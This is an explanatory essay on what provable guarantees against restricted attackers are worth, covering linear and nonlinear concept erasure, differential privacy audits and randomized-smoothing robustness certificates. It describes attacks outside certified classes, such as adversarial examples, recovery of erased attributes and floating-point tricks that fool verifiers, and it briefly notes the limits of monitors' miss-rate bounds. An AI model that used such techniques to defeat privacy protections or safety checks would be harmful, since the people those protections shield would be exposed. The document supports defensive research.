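# What safety guarantees against a restricted adversary class are worth

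## What a guarantee against a restricted attacker says

AI systems face several kinds of adversary. Someone may alter a photograph imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels it. Someone may study a trained model to find out whether its training data included a particular patient's record. Or the system itself may behave worse in use than it did in testing. Researchers have defences with mathematical proofs for some of these threats, but the proofs usually cover only a stated set of attackers. This set is called the adversary class, and it is defined by what its members can compute, change, know or do. A restricted guarantee is a proved bound on harm or leakage that holds for every attacker in the class, but not necessarily for attackers outside it.

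The main appeal of a guarantee against a restricted attacker is that it covers attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as they fall inside the class. But some of the sharpest critics of these guarantees work on them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the certificates researchers issue for classifiers may amount to "more security theater than actual security", especially for users who overlook the conditions attached.

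One guarantee against a restricted attacker is that no linear probe can recover gender from a given set of embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a text or an image, and a probe is a small model trained to read a property from those numbers. A linear probe can only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced a method of the same name that edits embeddings to make such claims true, and tested it on short biographies as represented by the language model BERT. After the edit, logistic regression, a standard linear probe, guessed gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. This is a real achievement, because gender can be recovered almost completely from the unedited embeddings. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest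 and Lemberger, 2025), a nonlinear probe trained on unedited BERT embeddings from the same collection of biographies identified gender with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for guessing.

An experiment in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what the claim leaves out. The researchers applied LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrity face photographs, then trained attackers to recover the erased attributes. They scored each attacker by the chance that it ranks a random person who has the attribute above a random person who lacks it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the photographs used to fit the eraser, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the mathematics requires. On new photographs, linear probes scored 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model. A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in a representation nonlinearly, scored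 0.863 to 0.903. These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers only linear probes on the photographs used for fitting.

### The general form

Most guarantees of this kind have the same shape:

for every attacker A in class C, success(A, S) ≤ b

C is the adversary class, S is the system the proof analyses, success is a way of scoring attackers, and b is the highest score any attacker in C can get. The class comes from a threat model, the designer's description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and means.

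The guarantee depends on how the attacker's success is measured. LEACE achieves linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept beats a constant guess when scored by a convex loss. Convex losses include most of the usual penalties for wrong predictions, but the guarantee can fail under other measures. For example, He and colleagues point out that some linear scores may still rank people by the erased attribute better than chance, even on the fitting data, because ranking is not a convex loss.

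The size of b also matters, because a proved bound can be too weak to be useful. Differential privacy limits how much one record's presence can change the probability of any output to a factor of about e to the power epsilon, where epsilon is its main parameter. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) note that private training on a standard image benchmark needed an epsilon of about 8 to pass 80% accuracy. That allows a factor of roughly 3,000, and they call the worst-case meaning of such a figure dubious.

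Some guarantees also include a small probability that the bound itself is wrong. Cullen and colleagues contrast two ways of certifying a classifier. Exact methods trace the effect of every permitted change through the network. Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and estimates how often it predicts each class, so its result holds only at a chosen confidence level. The remaining probability is the chance that an unlucky sample made the bound wrong, which is easily confused with the chance that an attacker succeeds.

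Ratings for safes and doors have the same structure, but they are based on tests instead of proofs. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* defines the threat by the tools, the number of aggressors and the sophistication of the attack. For a safe's TL-15 rating, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers attack the safe with the manufacturer's drawings in hand. They have fifteen minutes, counted only while a tool is at work, to open the door or cut a hole of at least six square inches. The test covers the door and front face. UL (2009), the body behind the rating, has a separate class, TL-15X6, for safes whose whole body faces the same attack.

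Researchers restrict the class in five main ways:

- By the function the attacker computes. Linear erasure holds against linear probes only.
- By the size of the change. A certified radius is the distance within which no change to a given input can alter the classifier's prediction.
- By the fact under protection. Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from one record's presence, and permits inferences about a person that follow from statistics on the whole population.
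- By the behaviour seen in testing. A monitor scores another system's behaviour and raises an alarm above a threshold, and a bound on its miss rate (the share of harmful cases that raise no alarm) applies to cases like those in the test.
- By computing power. Cryptographic guarantees hold against anyone who cannot carry out an infeasible amount of computation.

Designers accept these limits because they often cannot prove a guarantee against unrestricted attackers. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is infeasible to edit an embedding to stop every nonlinear reader without wrecking it, unless the process that produced the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the embedding could hold the concept in encrypted form, and the eraser would have to find something it cannot decode. Guarantees against a wider class of attackers still tend to leave some out. Kernel methods, for instance,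 map the embedding through a fixed nonlinear transformation and then erase linearly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, observe that this protects against linear readers of the transformed numbers, but a reader that finds nonlinear patterns in them can still recover the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a nonlinear guarantee from two conditions, that the edited representation is independent of the concept and that a decoder can reconstruct the original from the edited representation and the concept together. A trained network then has to meet those conditions.

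### Proofs, audits and defences that have survived so far

A proof gives an upper bound on an attacker's success. An auditor instead attacks the system, measures how often the attack works, and uses the result to set a lower bound on the true leakage.

Differential privacy limits how well an attacker with access to a trained model can guess whether a particular example was in its training data. If the model has privacy budget (epsilon, delta), where delta is a small allowance, the rate of correct "yes" guesses, minus delta, is at most e to the power epsilon times the rate of false "yes" guesses. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested a published training method with a claimed epsilon of 0.21, which permits a ratio of about 1.23. They trained 100,000 models on a set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image.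 Their attack produced a "yes" for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. Even after a generous allowance for chance, the ratio was above 16, which puts epsilon above 2.79 and shows that the claimed value was false.

An audit can refute a guarantee in this way but not confirm it. Tramèr and colleagues note that if their image had not exposed a leak, the guarantee would still have had to hold for every other image they might have tried.

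A defence that has only survived the known attacks has no theorem behind it. Like an audit that fails to find a flaw, those attacks give a lower bound on the attacker's success but no upper bound. Cullen and colleagues recount a discouraging history of image classifiers, in which attackers needed only one route that the defender had not thought of. Training on attacked examples countered the early one-step attacks, so attackers moved to several steps. Defensive distillation countered those, and attackers then targeted distillation.

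When a system has both a proof and an audit, its true leakage lies between the proof's upper bound and the audit's lower bound. *It's Our Loss* (2024) explains that a gap between them means either that a better attacker would do more damage or that a better proof would lower the upper bound. Both happen. Standard privacy proofs assume that the attacker sees every intermediate version of a model during training, but developers often release only the last one, so the proven bound may overstate what a real attacker can learn. Audits can also understate leakage. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports audits of training runs with a claimed epsilon of 1.27 and deliberately too little noise. One method of estimating epsilon from the attack's hits and misses failed to detect the violation even when the true bound was 2.17, while a more sensitive method detected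 it when the true bound was 1.57.

Modi and colleagues report that existing audits of DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, come within about 30% of the proved bound on privacy loss under a broad range of threat models, so the proof cannot be very loose. When they added a filter that drops suspicious training examples, the proved bound did not change, but the audited figure fell to nearly zero. They say the filtered method may be far more private than its proof shows, or current audits may miss some leakage. They still want designers to aim for a low audited figure, which seems reasonable for comparing methods as long as readers remember that it measures resistance only to current attacks.

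### Three kinds of disappointment

The most familiar disappointment with such a guarantee is an attack outside the class it covers. A lock correctly rated as hard to pick can still be drilled open. The neural network that recovered attributes from the erased face embeddings was an attack of this kind. Rotating an image is another. The picture looks much the same to a person, but many pixels change at once, and Cullen and colleagues note that the usual certificates, which are based on pixel-by-pixel distance, are unlikely to cover it.

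A guarantee fails inside the class when an attack it covers succeeds anyway, because the proof is wrong or the running system differs from the one in the proof. British door locks illustrate the second cause. According to BSI, a lock can meet the three-star standard against cylinder snapping with either a three-star cylinder alone or a one-star cylinder and a two-star strengthened handle. If a householder fits the one-star cylinder with an ordinary handle, the three-star rating doesn't apply to that combination.

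Software has many places where an error can make a guarantee false. The false claim that Tramèr and colleagues caught came from a coding error. The program divided by the batch size once too often when it calculated how much noise to add, so with batches of 4,096 examples, the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 violations that affect their guarantees. Software that certifies classifiers as robust can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a toy network with weights so small that an earlier certifier rounded its sensitivity to zero and declared it robust to changes of any size, although it was highly fragile.

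Correct code does not entirely remove the problem. Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly on a chosen machine, and they could fool every verifier they tested. This attack requires a malicious designer who knows where the network will run, so it is a narrower danger than an ordinary bug.

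The last kind is a true theorem about the wrong property. A safe's burglary rating, for example, can be correct without showing that the safe protects papers from fire. Cullen and colleagues give an example with classifiers. A certificate bounds the distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different answer, so a classifier that gives every input the same answer with the same confidence gets a certificate for every input, even though it is useless. An input that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate.

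He and colleagues found a subtler case in hospital X-rays. The embeddings were meant to support diagnosis of a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are correlated, so an attacker who knows only the diagnosis scores 0.886 at guessing whether there was a tube. After erasure, an attacker with only the embeddings scored 0.804, which looks safe by comparison, but one who also knew the diagnosis scored 0.771 among patients who shared it, where 0.5 would mean that the embeddings added nothing. Part of that leak arose because the attackers were neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. To separate this from the effect of knowing the diagnosis, the researchers fitted the eraser on the same embeddings they released, so that the guarantee held exactly, and allowed only a linear attacker. It still scored 0.564 in one diagnostic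 group and 0.530 in the other. Those leaks are small, and one could argue that an attacker who knows the diagnosis is already outside the restricted class.

The same paper has an example with no such loophole. Let the diagnosis and the tube each be a fair coin flip, and release a number that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. An attacker who has only that number can't learn anything about the tube, even with unlimited computing power, but one who also knows the diagnosis can always work out the tube from it.

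## Removing a concept so that no linear probe can read it

People erase concepts from embeddings for several reasons. An employer that sorts job applications with a language model may want embeddings with no trace of gender, so that a classifier trained on them can't discriminate by it. A hospital may want to share embeddings of X-rays instead of the X-rays themselves, without revealing more about its patients than the recipients need. Researchers who study how language models work sometimes delete a concept, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, to find out whether the model was using it. All of them need an edit that removes one property and leaves the rest of the embedding alone.

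Early methods worked by trial and error. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe to predict the concept, deletes the directions the probe relied on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until probes can no longer predict the concept. This can take dozens of rounds, and each round may delete useful information. When Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of INLP to remove parts of speech from BERT's embeddings, it deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict them better than always guessing the most common one. A later method, R-LACE, trains a probe and an eraser against each other. It almost completely erased gender with a small edit, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster because it uses a theorem to calculate the best edit directly.

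### Why equal averages are enough

A linear probe maps an embedding x to the output b + Ax, where A holds the weights and b is a constant. A loss L scores the output against the true class z, and lower is better. The loss is convex if its value midway between two outputs is never more than the average of its values at those outputs. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear probe beats the best constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same average embedding.

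To see why equal averages are enough, take any linear probe and look at its average loss on one class. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The probe is linear, so its average output on the class is its output on the class's average embedding. Together these give

E[L(b + AX, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(b + A·E[X | Z = z], z)

Suppose that every class has the same average embedding, μ. The right-hand side becomes L(b + Aμ, z), the loss of a probe that ignores the embedding and always outputs b + Aμ. This is true for every class, so the original probe's overall loss is at least that of this constant probe. Since this holds for any A and b, no linear probe can do better than the best constant.

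Conversely, if the class averages differ, some linear probe beats a constant guess. The proof uses cross-entropy, the loss behind logistic regression. It starts from the best constant guess, which gives each class its base rate, and changes the weights slightly. The loss changes at a rate proportional to the difference between a class's average embedding and the average embedding of all other examples. If that difference isn't zero, a small change in the right direction lowers the loss.

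You can check whether a set of embeddings is safe from linear probes by comparing the average embedding of each class, without training an attacker. Equal averages are equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate of the embedding and the class label, so an eraser only has to remove that covariance. The theorem also shows that three older erasers give full linear protection with suitable settings, which their inventors hadn't been able to prove.

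### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many edits make the averages equal, including one that replaces every embedding with zeros. LEACE chooses the linear edit that moves the embeddings least, as measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The matrix W whitens the data by rescaling and mixing the coordinates until they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. P then projects onto the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The result is the part of the embedding that is linearly related to the concept, which the formula subtracts from the original embedding.

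For example, suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂ = x₁ + z, where x₁ and the concept z are independent and each is +1 or −1 at random. We can whiten this pair by replacing it with x₁ and x₂ − x₁, which are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The formula uses a rotated version of these, with the same result. Only x₂ − x₁ covaries with the concept. In the original coordinates that part is (0, x₂ − x₁), and subtracting it leaves (x₁, x₁).

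A cruder eraser would set x₂ to zero and leave (x₁, 0). That also hides the concept, but it moves the embeddings by twice the mean squared distance, because it discards the copy of x₁ inside x₂. Earlier linear erasers often made this mistake. They used orthogonal projections, which give the nearest point in a chosen subspace, but the theorem allows a better choice of subspace. LEACE's choice remains the best even when the distance weights some directions more than others. LEACE also deletes only one dimension for a concept with two classes, and 17 for the 18 parts of speech that INLP failed to remove even after deleting 360 dimensions.

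### Reading a concept that LEACE has erased

In that example the edit removes the concept completely because the embedding stored it linearly, but the theorem also covers embeddings that don't. Suppose the embedding is a single number. Members of class 0 have −1 or +1, members of class 1 have −2 or +2, and all four cases are equally likely. Both classes average 0, so the numbers already meet the theorem's condition and LEACE would leave them unchanged. But anyone who squares the number gets 1 for class 0 and 4 for class 1, and can identify the class every time.

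Even a simple threshold does better than guessing here. The rule "class 1 if the number is above 1.5" is right about everyone in class 0 and half of class 1, so its accuracy is 75%. This rule is linear, but its success is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses, because accuracy isn't one. Under a convex loss, whatever a probe gains on the members of class 1 at +2, it loses at least as much on those at −2, whereas accuracy counts every mistake equally, however bad it is.

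The gap is much larger when the values within a class are heavily skewed. If every member of class 0 has the value 0, and members of class 1 have +1 in 99% of cases and −99 in the rest, the class averages are still equal, but a threshold of 0.5 is right 99.5% of the time when the classes are the same size. Logistic regression trained to its optimum on these values would still output a constant, but an attacker who searches directly for good thresholds would easily find the rule. Real embeddings are unlikely to be this extreme.

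*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) instead uses a definition based on accuracy. Suppose the two classes are equally common and no linear rule beats guessing by as much as ε. Then for any linear classifier with two possible answers, the differences between the classes in how often they get each answer add up to at most 4ε. This bound is closer to what an employer worried about discrimination would want to know. The definition is also stricter than the condition LEACE enforces, as the threshold examples show.

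The biography experiment gives some idea of how much linear erasure helps with fairness in practice. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap in true positive rates between women and men, such as the difference between the shares of female and male surgeons whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons. The root-mean-square gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure. The classifier's errors also followed the sex ratio of each profession less closely, with the correlation falling from 0.867 to 0.392. But when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose again to 0.158, which wiped out about two thirds of the improvement. Refitting raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, to 78.1%.

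The rebound is consistent with the theorem. LEACE equalises the average scores of all women and all men, while the gap compares women and men in the same profession. A profession classifier also picks the highest of 28 scores, which a linear probe can't do because the choice isn't linear in the embedding, even though each score is.

Ravfogel and colleagues show that a classifier's predicted labels can reveal a concept that no linear probe can read. For example, suppose embeddings with two coordinates form four equally large clusters around (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class of the concept, and the other two belong to the other class. Both classes average (0, 0), so no linear probe can beat a constant prediction. But a softmax classifier, the standard kind for choosing among several labels, can be trained with four labels whose weights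 point towards the four clusters. It gives each point the label of its cluster, so someone who sees only that label can work out the concept every time. The same construction works whenever straight boundaries divide the space into regions and all points in each region share a class.

With only two labels, the leak disappears under some simplifying assumptions. Ravfogel and colleagues consider models that output one of two fixed probabilities, depending on which side of a boundary the embedding is on. If one such model takes another's output as its input, the pair is equivalent to a single model of the same kind applied directly to the embedding. The pair therefore can't recover gender, because the guarantee ensures that no single model of this kind can.

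They tested both cases on biographies after erasing gender with R-LACE. Classifiers that distinguished between two professions revealed little about gender in their predictions. The researchers then trained classifiers with more labels to reveal as much about gender as possible, and 4 to 8 labels were enough to recover almost all of the information. This is a worst case because the labels weren't professions, and ordinary classifiers may leak less. The experiment still undermines a common argument for linear erasure, that a language model's last layer can't recover an erased concept because the layer is linear. The layer's scores are linear, but the model then uses them to choose a word, which is a nonlinear step.

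### When the hidden attribute is correlated with the task

He and colleagues tested LEACE in a setting close to real data sharing. A custodian, such as a hospital, erases a sensitive attribute from its embeddings and releases them so that others can train models for an authorised task. The attacker already knows the attribute for some people in the release, perhaps because they are the attacker's own patients, and uses their data to train a model that infers the attribute for the rest. In the main tests, the researchers used three separate groups of people to fit the eraser, train the attackers and score the results.

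For the face photographs, they chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, such as smiling as the task and high cheekbones as the secret, and had enough data to test 85. They also set aside 80% of the people until the main experiment. The linear probe's score of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data is not evidence of safety. Once the averages are equal, a fully trained logistic regression outputs a constant, which always scores 0.5, so a custodian who runs this check will pass it whatever else the embeddings reveal.

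Linear attackers did slightly better than chance on new people because the class averages were no longer exactly equal. That difference shrinks as the fitting sample grows relative to the number of dimensions. More data wouldn't have stopped the small neural networks, which are nonlinear. When they were also given the task label, LEACE left them with between 91.5% and 97.3% of their advantage over guessing.

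The hospital X-rays are a harder case because the secret and the task are closely related. In 19,237 chest X-rays taken at Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, 88% of the images that show a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, attackers scored 0.870 at detecting the tube before erasure and 0.771 after it. Linear attackers' scores fell further, from 0.822 to 0.606, but were still better than chance.

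Some of what remained was unavoidable. He and colleagues prove that when the diagnosis and the secret are correlated, an embedding can't protect the secret from linear probes both across the whole population and within each diagnosis unless it loses its linear information about the diagnosis.

To prove this, suppose that some linear score averages a for patients with a collapsed lung and b for those without. If the embedding is guarded within each diagnosis, these averages are the same whether or not there is a tube. Images with a tube then average 0.88a + 0.12b, and images without one average 0.11a + 0.89b. The difference is 0.77(a − b). Guardedness in the whole population requires this to be zero, so a must equal b, and the score does not distinguish the diagnoses on average. The same argument works for any nonzero correlation.

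A method that ignores the diagnosis must therefore damage the diagnostic signal, leak the concept among patients with the same diagnosis, or both. LEACE did both. It lowered a linear classifier's score at detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and made lungs already treated with a tube harder to detect than untreated ones. A neural network's score fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. So LEACE mainly hurt honest recipients who used linear models, while attackers with nonlinear models could still detect the tube.

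He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the averages within each diagnosis and leaves the overall correlation alone. With this method, the linear classifier scored 0.865 at the diagnosis. Attackers who knew the diagnosis scored 0.767 at detecting the tube, about the same as after LEACE. An attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.857, up from 0.804. This increase matters little if the recipients are supposed to learn the diagnosis anyway, because knowing the diagnosis alone is enough to score 0.886.

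TC-LEACE seems the better choice for strongly correlated attributes, though the evidence is limited. The medical test used only one pair of attributes, and only 34 images in each test group had a tube without a collapsed lung. On the faces, where most correlations were weak, a planned test of whether TC-LEACE harmed linear classifiers less was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

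A poorly chosen eraser can also make the leak worse. Another published method subtracts the average difference between patients with and without the sensitive attribute. In the X-rays, much of that difference came from the diagnosis, so subtracting it pushed apart the embeddings of patients with and without a tube who shared a diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, neural attackers' scores were 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the unedited embeddings.

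### Erasing for nonlinear readers

The edited embedding would have to be statistically independent of the concept to stop every possible probe, linear or not, from reading it. This means that the embedding's whole distribution, not just its average, must be the same for every class. Several recent methods aim for this, and they differ in how they measure dependence and how they try to keep the rest of the information.

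Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, projects the embeddings onto fewer dimensions, chosen to make the distributions of the classes match. It measures the mismatch by mapping each embedding to a very large set of nonlinear features and comparing the averages of those features between classes. This measure is called maximum mean discrepancy, and if its true value is zero, the distributions are identical. The user decides how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer gives stronger erasure. LEOPARD works better after a preliminary linear step based on LEACE, because in practice its training doesn't fully equalise the classes' average embeddings.

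Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, edits the embeddings in rounds, using a small neural network in each. Each network is trained to reduce a kernel-based measure of dependence on the concept (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC) while keeping dependence on the original embedding high. If task labels are available, the training also aims to preserve dependence on them. Between rounds, the method selects features that carry useful information but add nothing about the concept. Because erasure is gradual, it is possible to plot how much task accuracy is lost at each step. The loss varies between language models. On embeddings from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using profession labels, Obliviator brought accuracy at predicting gender close to chance with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss depends partly on how a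 model stores gender and profession, and not only on how the two are related in the world.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress data and then reconstruct it. The encoder produces the erased embedding, and the decoder reconstructs the original from that embedding plus the correct value of the concept. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for dependence between the erased embedding and the concept, measured by HSIC. Because the decoder is given the concept, the erased embedding doesn't need to contain it.

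The table compares the three methods on BERT embeddings of the biographies. Before erasure, a classifier identifies about 80% of professions and nearly all genders correctly. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time. The papers used different probes and data splits, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Results from |
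|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |

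The autoencoder clearly has the best accuracy of these. A theorem also shows that if the erased embedding is independent of the concept, and the decoder can reconstruct the original perfectly, then the erased embedding keeps as much information about the original as any representation independent of the concept could. This is because, once the concept is known, the original and the erased embedding determine each other and so hold the same amount of information, which is the most an embedding independent of the concept can hold.

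This result is useful for understanding what the edit preserves, but it adds little about protection. If the edited embedding is independent of the concept, then almost by definition no reader can do better than guessing. However, training uses a finite sample and may not achieve independence. The theorem also assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of the concept, which is false for the biographies because some professions have many more women than others. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption did only a little harm.

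Perfect independence wouldn't resolve the conflict between global and within-task protection either. He and colleagues also prove a version of their result for readers of any kind. If a binary task is correlated with the secret, an embedding that is independent of the secret but still carries information about the task must give anyone who knows the task label more information about the secret than the label alone does. A hospital with a perfect nonlinear eraser would still have to choose which kind of leak to prevent.

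### Why failed probes are not a proof

Since training may not achieve independence, the evidence for nonlinear erasure is mostly that probes fail to find the concept. But a probe can fail even when the concept is still there. In one of their own experiments, Akbari and colleagues erased gender in a single step with a larger network, and neural probes then performed at chance. A support vector machine, another nonlinear classifier, still scored about 80%. When they reduced the embedding to fewer dimensions and retrained the neural probes, these did about as well as the support vector machine. The erasure had left gender information in the embedding, and the neural probes had missed it because they were hard to train.

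They responded by testing each method with ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines) and reporting the best probe's score. They also checked whether a deep network could fit its training data after erasure. Its training accuracy fell close to chance, which is better evidence than a low score on new data, because a flexible network can usually memorise any pattern that separates the classes. Anyone who evaluates an eraser should take both precautions. However, they cover only the probes that the researchers tried, and a concept could remain in encrypted form that no feasible probe could read. Earlier erasers that trained against an adversary also looked successful until other researchers trained fresh adversaries on the erased data and recovered the concept.

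### Where a linear guarantee is enough

Linear erasure has advantages over these methods when its assumptions fit. If only linear models trained with a convex loss will ever read the embeddings, the theorem covers every reader, and having a fixed linear reader is one of the better reasons to rely on erasure. On the biographies, LEACE lowered profession accuracy by only two percentage points and came with a proof. The nonlinear methods in the table lowered it by between 6 and 26 points, and their protection is supported only by the tests it has passed.

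Erasing a concept is also useful in experiments on how language models work. These experiments involve no attacker, because the model was trained before the edit and can't adapt to it. Researchers erase a concept from the model's internal representations and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. If it gets much worse, it was probably using what they removed. This inference requires an edit that removes the concept and disturbs little else, which LEACE was designed to do.

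The choice of eraser can change the conclusion. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE did little until layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11. INLP had deleted hundreds of dimensions, so its result could easily reflect general damage to the representation.

They also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models. An edit to one layer changes the input to the next, so they fitted the erasers from the first layer to the last. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the model seems to depend heavily on this linearly stored information.

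SAL, an older eraser that satisfies the same theorem, raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from a simple model based only on how common each word or word fragment is. Both erasers remove the linear information about parts of speech, so the extra error with SAL probably comes from damage to other information. In these experiments, the size of the edit matters as much as the guarantee. It would also be hard to interpret a result where erasure had no effect, because the model's later layers are nonlinear and could use any nonlinear traces that remain.

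Belrose and colleagues suggest that developers might one day keep erasers in place while training a model, so that it never learns to rely on a forbidden concept. That would be a much harder test, because training adjusts the whole network to reduce its error. If the concept is useful, the network may store it in a nonlinear form that the erasers don't remove.

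## Certified robustness radii for classifiers

Certified robustness covers only attackers who change the input by no more than a set amount. These attackers make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Adversarial examples are easy to make for most image classifiers. An attacker who has the network can calculate which tiny adjustment to each pixel would most raise the score of a wrong label, apply it, and repeat until the label changes. The altered picture usually looks the same as the original to a person.

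To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers measure a change to that list with one of several norms:

- The L2 norm is ordinary distance. Square the change to each number, add up the squares and take the square root.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one number.
- The L0 norm is how many numbers changed.

Changing one number by 1 and changing each of 100 numbers by 0.1 both have an L2 size of 1, but their L∞ sizes are 1 and 0.1. The choice of norm is therefore part of the adversary class. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) note in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that modern classifiers often get almost every image wrong when an attacker can make changes with an L2 size as small as 0.5.

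### Certifying by a noisy vote

The most widely used certificate for large networks comes from randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into a new one that votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard version:

1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, and run the classifier on the result.
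2. Repeat this with fresh noise, 100,000 times in their experiments, and count how often the leading label comes up. (A separate run of 100 copies picks the label to count.)
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy this label. The bound allows for an unlucky sample, and has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If p is above one half, output the label with a certified radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

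Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If σ is 0.5 and 99,100 of the 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound is just over 0.99 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. This radius applies to the classifier that votes over the noisy copies, and the network inside it may be as fragile as before.

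Even if all 100,000 copies agree, we can conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example. A larger radius requires more noise, which makes the image harder to recognise.

### Why the vote is hard to overturn

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. The classifier gives label A to at least a share p of the noisy copies of the image. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, every noisy copy shifts by δ too. The proof has to show that more than half of the shifted copies still get label A.

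Nothing is known about the classifier except its share of A labels in the original cloud, so the proof looks for the worst classifier that has this share. Such a classifier would put its A labels on points that are common in the original cloud but rare in the moved one. With Gaussian noise, the ratio between the two depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the move. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with A on the near side and B on the far side. (A classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, has the same argument at its core.)

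For the A side to hold a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from its centre. After the move, the share labelled A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the move. This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, the boundary is 1.16 from the centre of the cloud, so a move of 1.16 puts the centre on the boundary and ties the vote. Any other classifier with the same share of A labels does at least as well.

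The theorem makes no assumptions about the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size or design, including ones that the defender can only query. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same vote would switch labels. A real network may well keep its label under larger changes.

In use, the defender sees an image only after any attack on it, but the guarantee still applies because distance is the same in both directions. If the received image has a certified radius of 1.16 and the attacker changed it by less than that, the attack did not change the label. Cohen and colleagues point out that the attacker may still be able to prevent an answer, because a change slightly smaller than the radius can bring the vote close enough to a tie that the classifier usually abstains.

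### What a radius of 1.16 covers

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers. An attacker who spreads an L2 change of 1.16 evenly over them changes each by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003. Image files usually store each number as one of 256 levels, so this is about three quarters of one level. The table gives the L2 sizes of some other changes to such an image.

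| Change | L2 size | Within a radius of 1.16? |
|---|---|---|
| One number from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1,000 numbers by 8 levels each | 0.99 | Yes |
| Every number by 1 level | 1.52 | No |
| Every number by 8 levels | 12.2 | No |
| A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each number by 0.5 | 17.3 | No |

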